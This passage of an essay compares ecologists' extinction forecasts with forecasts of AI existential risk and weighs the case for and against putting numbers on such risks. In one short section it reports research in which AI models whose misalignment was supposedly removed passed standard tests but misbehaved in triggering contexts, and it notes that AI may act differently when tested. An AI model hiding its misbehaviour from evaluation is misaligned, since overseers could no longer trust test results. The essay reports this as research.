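Newspapers reported that species "committed to extinction" by 2050 would be extinct by then. Toby Ord's best-known estimate has been misreported in a similar way. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause in the next century at 1 in 6. Stern (2023), *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?*, reports this correctly in the text, but the headline replaces "existential catastrophe" with "extinction". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can also cover permanent disempowerment or the collapse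 of civilisation.

People also dropped the conditions attached to the 5,000-adult rule, including the 40-generation horizon behind it. Flather, Hayward and colleagues, in *A general target for MVPs* (2011), describe how its supporters called it a "useful benchmark" and another paper then used it as an "empirically supported" threshold for deciding which species to save. People were soon citing such advice in legal and political challenges to land management. Some managers therefore disliked general rules, fearing they would be held to a number that did not suit their case.

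### Problems that ecologists do not have

Ecologists can pool data from many populations, while AI forecasters have only one humanity to study. Ecologists also know what to count. Their extinction formula starts from the current number of animals divided by the extinction threshold, and nobody can supply that ratio for AI. Benchmark scores, spending on computing and the number of tasks people hand over to machines can all be measured, but forecasters have no agreed level of any of them that means catastrophe.

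Salmon surveys taken twenty years apart count the same kind of animal, but AI developers replace their systems within months, so a long record of AI behaviour mostly describes systems that few people still use.

AI systems may also behave differently during tests. Individual deer can hide from a surveyor, but a herd cannot fake growth throughout a survey. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which attempts to remove emergent misalignment only hid it. The models passed standard tests but then misbehaved in contexts that triggered the misalignment.

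People's reactions complicate ecological forecasts too, as they did for the Spanish vultures. But AI forecasts predict the behaviour of the same developers and governments who read them. A warning might lead a government to regulate, or convince a rival that the technology is powerful enough to race for. AI systems are also trained on text about AI. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites research on how such text can cause "self-fulfilling (mis)alignment", so a widely read prediction of misbehaviour might make misbehaviour slightly more likely.

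A reader's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that AI risk also lacks the kind of baseline that asteroid risk has. Astronomers can estimate the danger from an asteroid if nobody tries to deflect it, and then ask how much deflection would help. But AI wouldn't exist without human activity, and developers work on control anyway because customers want products that follow instructions. The reader concludes that probabilities are "entirely useless" here. That goes too far, because forecasters can compare two specified policies without knowing what would happen if nobody did any safety work, and ecologists often use current management as their baseline.

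### What AI researchers can do that ecologists cannot

An ecologist who fences off a herd's range and sees the herd recover cannot rerun the same years without the fence. But AI researchers can copy a model, train only one copy on some extra data, and give both the same 1,000 tasks. If one copy misbehaves in 60 tasks and the other in 20, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the researchers can repeat the training to make sure.

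AI researchers can also look inside a model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* cites studies of internal features that control emergent misalignment, and of models deliberately given this flaw for study. An ecologist can read an animal's genome but cannot adjust one process inside the animal and immediately repeat its life to see what changes.

These methods can provide good evidence about particular steps in a chain like Carlsmith's, such as how often training produces a certain kind of misbehaviour. They provide much less evidence about how criminals, markets or governments will respond to a new system, and researchers cannot test those responses on copies of the world.

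### The case against using a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on forecasts of human extinction from AI, though not to making such forecasts as an academic exercise. In their view, a state that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the free release of AI models, must justify this with more than controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They find none of the published probabilities adequately justified.

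An insurer can justify the probability of a car accident from past accidents, but no past event closely resembles extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reject animal extinctions as a guide. They are right that the share of species that have died out is no evidence about superintelligent machines, but the mistakes people make in estimating extinction risk are still relevant. Scientists can estimate the danger from asteroids by combining thousands of observed impacts with physics. No comparable theory exists for AI, whose risks depend on future technology and politics.

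That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least 100 times lower.

They also argue that we cannot tell from track records whom to trust, because scoring barely penalises people who overestimate rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If they answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about 100 million questions to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored higher on a common measure.

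This makes the problem look harder than it is, because the two forecasters are equally good on nearly all of those questions. An organiser could ask only about rare events. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, there would be a 95% chance of at least one. The organiser could therefore detect the overestimate, but still wouldn't know whether skill at predicting dam failures or bank collapses carries over to AI.

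Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to study its dangers. They set aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, arguing that the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident about what would raise it.

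### The case for writing a number down

Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that a probability is a clearer way of saying "unlikely". Risks of 5% and 25% are both "unlikely", but someone might act differently on them. Giving a number also doesn't imply much knowledge, since a person can reasonably give a 50% chance of heads both for a fair coin and for one that may be biased either way. In their later essay, Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this in principle but doubt that such numbers are good enough for public policy.

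Hickman (2024), who worked for Metaculus at the time, replied to them directly in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She points out that they also make a prediction when they call a risk "negligible", but in a word that readers will interpret differently. They also come close to giving a number. When an American official called her own 15% estimate techno-optimistic, they wrote that it was about a thousand times too high for that label, which puts their limit near 0.015%.

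Hickman also values numerical forecasts because other people can follow how they change. Metaculus users' combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion. But that was a short-term political question, the kind on which forecasters already had a good record.

One of her examples unintentionally supports her case. She imagines a sceptic who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk contributes one in 100,000 by itself, which is ten times the sceptic's total. Nobody could have found the mistake if the sceptic had only used words such as "negligible"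 and "more concerned".

Defenders of numerical estimates also argue that decisions imply probabilities even when nobody states them. Suppose a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage and a safety law would halve its probability. If the law costs $10 billion, it is worth passing if the risk is above 0.02%. If it costs $3 trillion, the risk must be above 6%. A government that rejects the cheaper law as poor value is acting as if the risk were below 0.02%.

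This reasoning gives only a limit on the implied risk, and it fails if the government has other reasons for its decision, such as doubting that the law would work. It also fails if people treat extinction as infinitely bad, because then even a tiny risk would justify any law, whatever its downsides. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal hell justifies believing in God.

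Lohn suggests keeping the probability but also asking experts to rate separately how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe happening. Lohn treats whatever remains as ignorance. The table shows two experts who both give a probability of 25%, which Lohn calculates by dividing the evidence for catastrophe by all the evidence.

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
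| Expert who claims to know everything relevant | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Expert who claims to know almost nothing | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% |

A government might respond to the first expert by preparing for a known risk and to the second by paying for research. But Lohn acknowledges that the extra answers are also guesses, and his formula can give odd results. For an expert with 15% evidence for catastrophe and none against, it gives a probability of 100%.

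### What ecology suggests about the dispute

The ecological record supports much of Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism. Ecologists with decades of counts often could not narrow an extinction probability to a useful range. In the Holmes team's data, their models gave almost no chance of extinction to most of the populations that died out. AI forecasters have far less data. A government would be unwise to base a decision on the difference between a 1% and a 3% estimate of extinction risk.

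But ecology gives little reason to prefer judgement without numbers. McCarthy and colleagues could measure how far judgement overestimated risk in their 2004 contest only because the entrants had written down probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to trust superforecasters over AI experts also looks weaker now that the tournament has been scored, because superforecasters had no overall advantage and did worse on AI.

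The dispute over the 5,000 rule was very similar. The title of ConservationBytes' *Not magic, but necessary* (2011) sums up the defence of the rule. Flather and colleagues replied that "a veneer of quantitative comparison is less honest" than broad risk categories based on several features of a species. Each side also said the other had come to agree with it.

Some evidence suggests that broad risk categories can work even when a model is wrong. Sabo, Holmes and Kareiva (2004), in *Efficacy of Simple Viability Models in Ecological Risk Assessment*, simulated populations whose growth depended on crowding, then fitted the random-walk model, which ignores crowding, to 20 years of counts. For the next 20 years, the model typically underestimated the chance of a 50% decline and overestimated the chance of a 75% decline. But when they sorted the risk of a 75% decline into five bands from "extremely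 low" to "extremely high", the model's estimate fell in the right band or a more cautious one in about 85% of cases.

The bands that Wisakanto and colleagues propose for AI would be less reliable because they have no 20-year record behind them, and an honest forecaster might have to name several bands.

### Precaution without a probability

Another view is that governments don't need a probability to act when the possible harm is severe and irreversible. Conservationists often act without one, for example when they list a species as Endangered because its numbers have halved.

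However, we can't decide which dangers deserve attention by severity alone. An alien invasion could be as bad as an AI catastrophe, but governments don't prepare for an invasion because they consider it too unlikely. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes the same difficulty in the debate over whether AI systems might suffer. Under the precautionary principle, people should protect any system with a significant probability of sentience, if doing so isn't too burdensome. But to apply the principle, they must judge whether a system's probability of sentience is significant, which is the question they couldn't answer in the first place.

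Precaution can also support opposite actions. When fewer than 30 California condors remained in the 1980s, conservationists disagreed about whether capturing them all or leaving some in the wild was safer, since either choice might have led to extinction. Stopping AI development might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also delay medical treatments for people who will die without them, or leave the field to less careful developers.

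These difficulties matter least for measures that are cheap and useful at any plausible level of risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) favours investments valuable across many scenarios, such as better safety testing, and advises against waiting for experts to agree. It also warns that many preparations may not be ready in time if human-level AI arrives as soon as some developers expect.

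Measures worth taking when the risk is negligible may also be far too weak when it is high. In the invented example, the $10 billion law is worth its cost at both the superforecasters' 2% risk of catastrophe by 2100 and the AI experts' 12%, so a government could pass it without deciding who is right. The $3 trillion law is worth its cost only if the risk is above 6%, and knowing that a catastrophe would be terrible does not show which side of 6% the risk is on.
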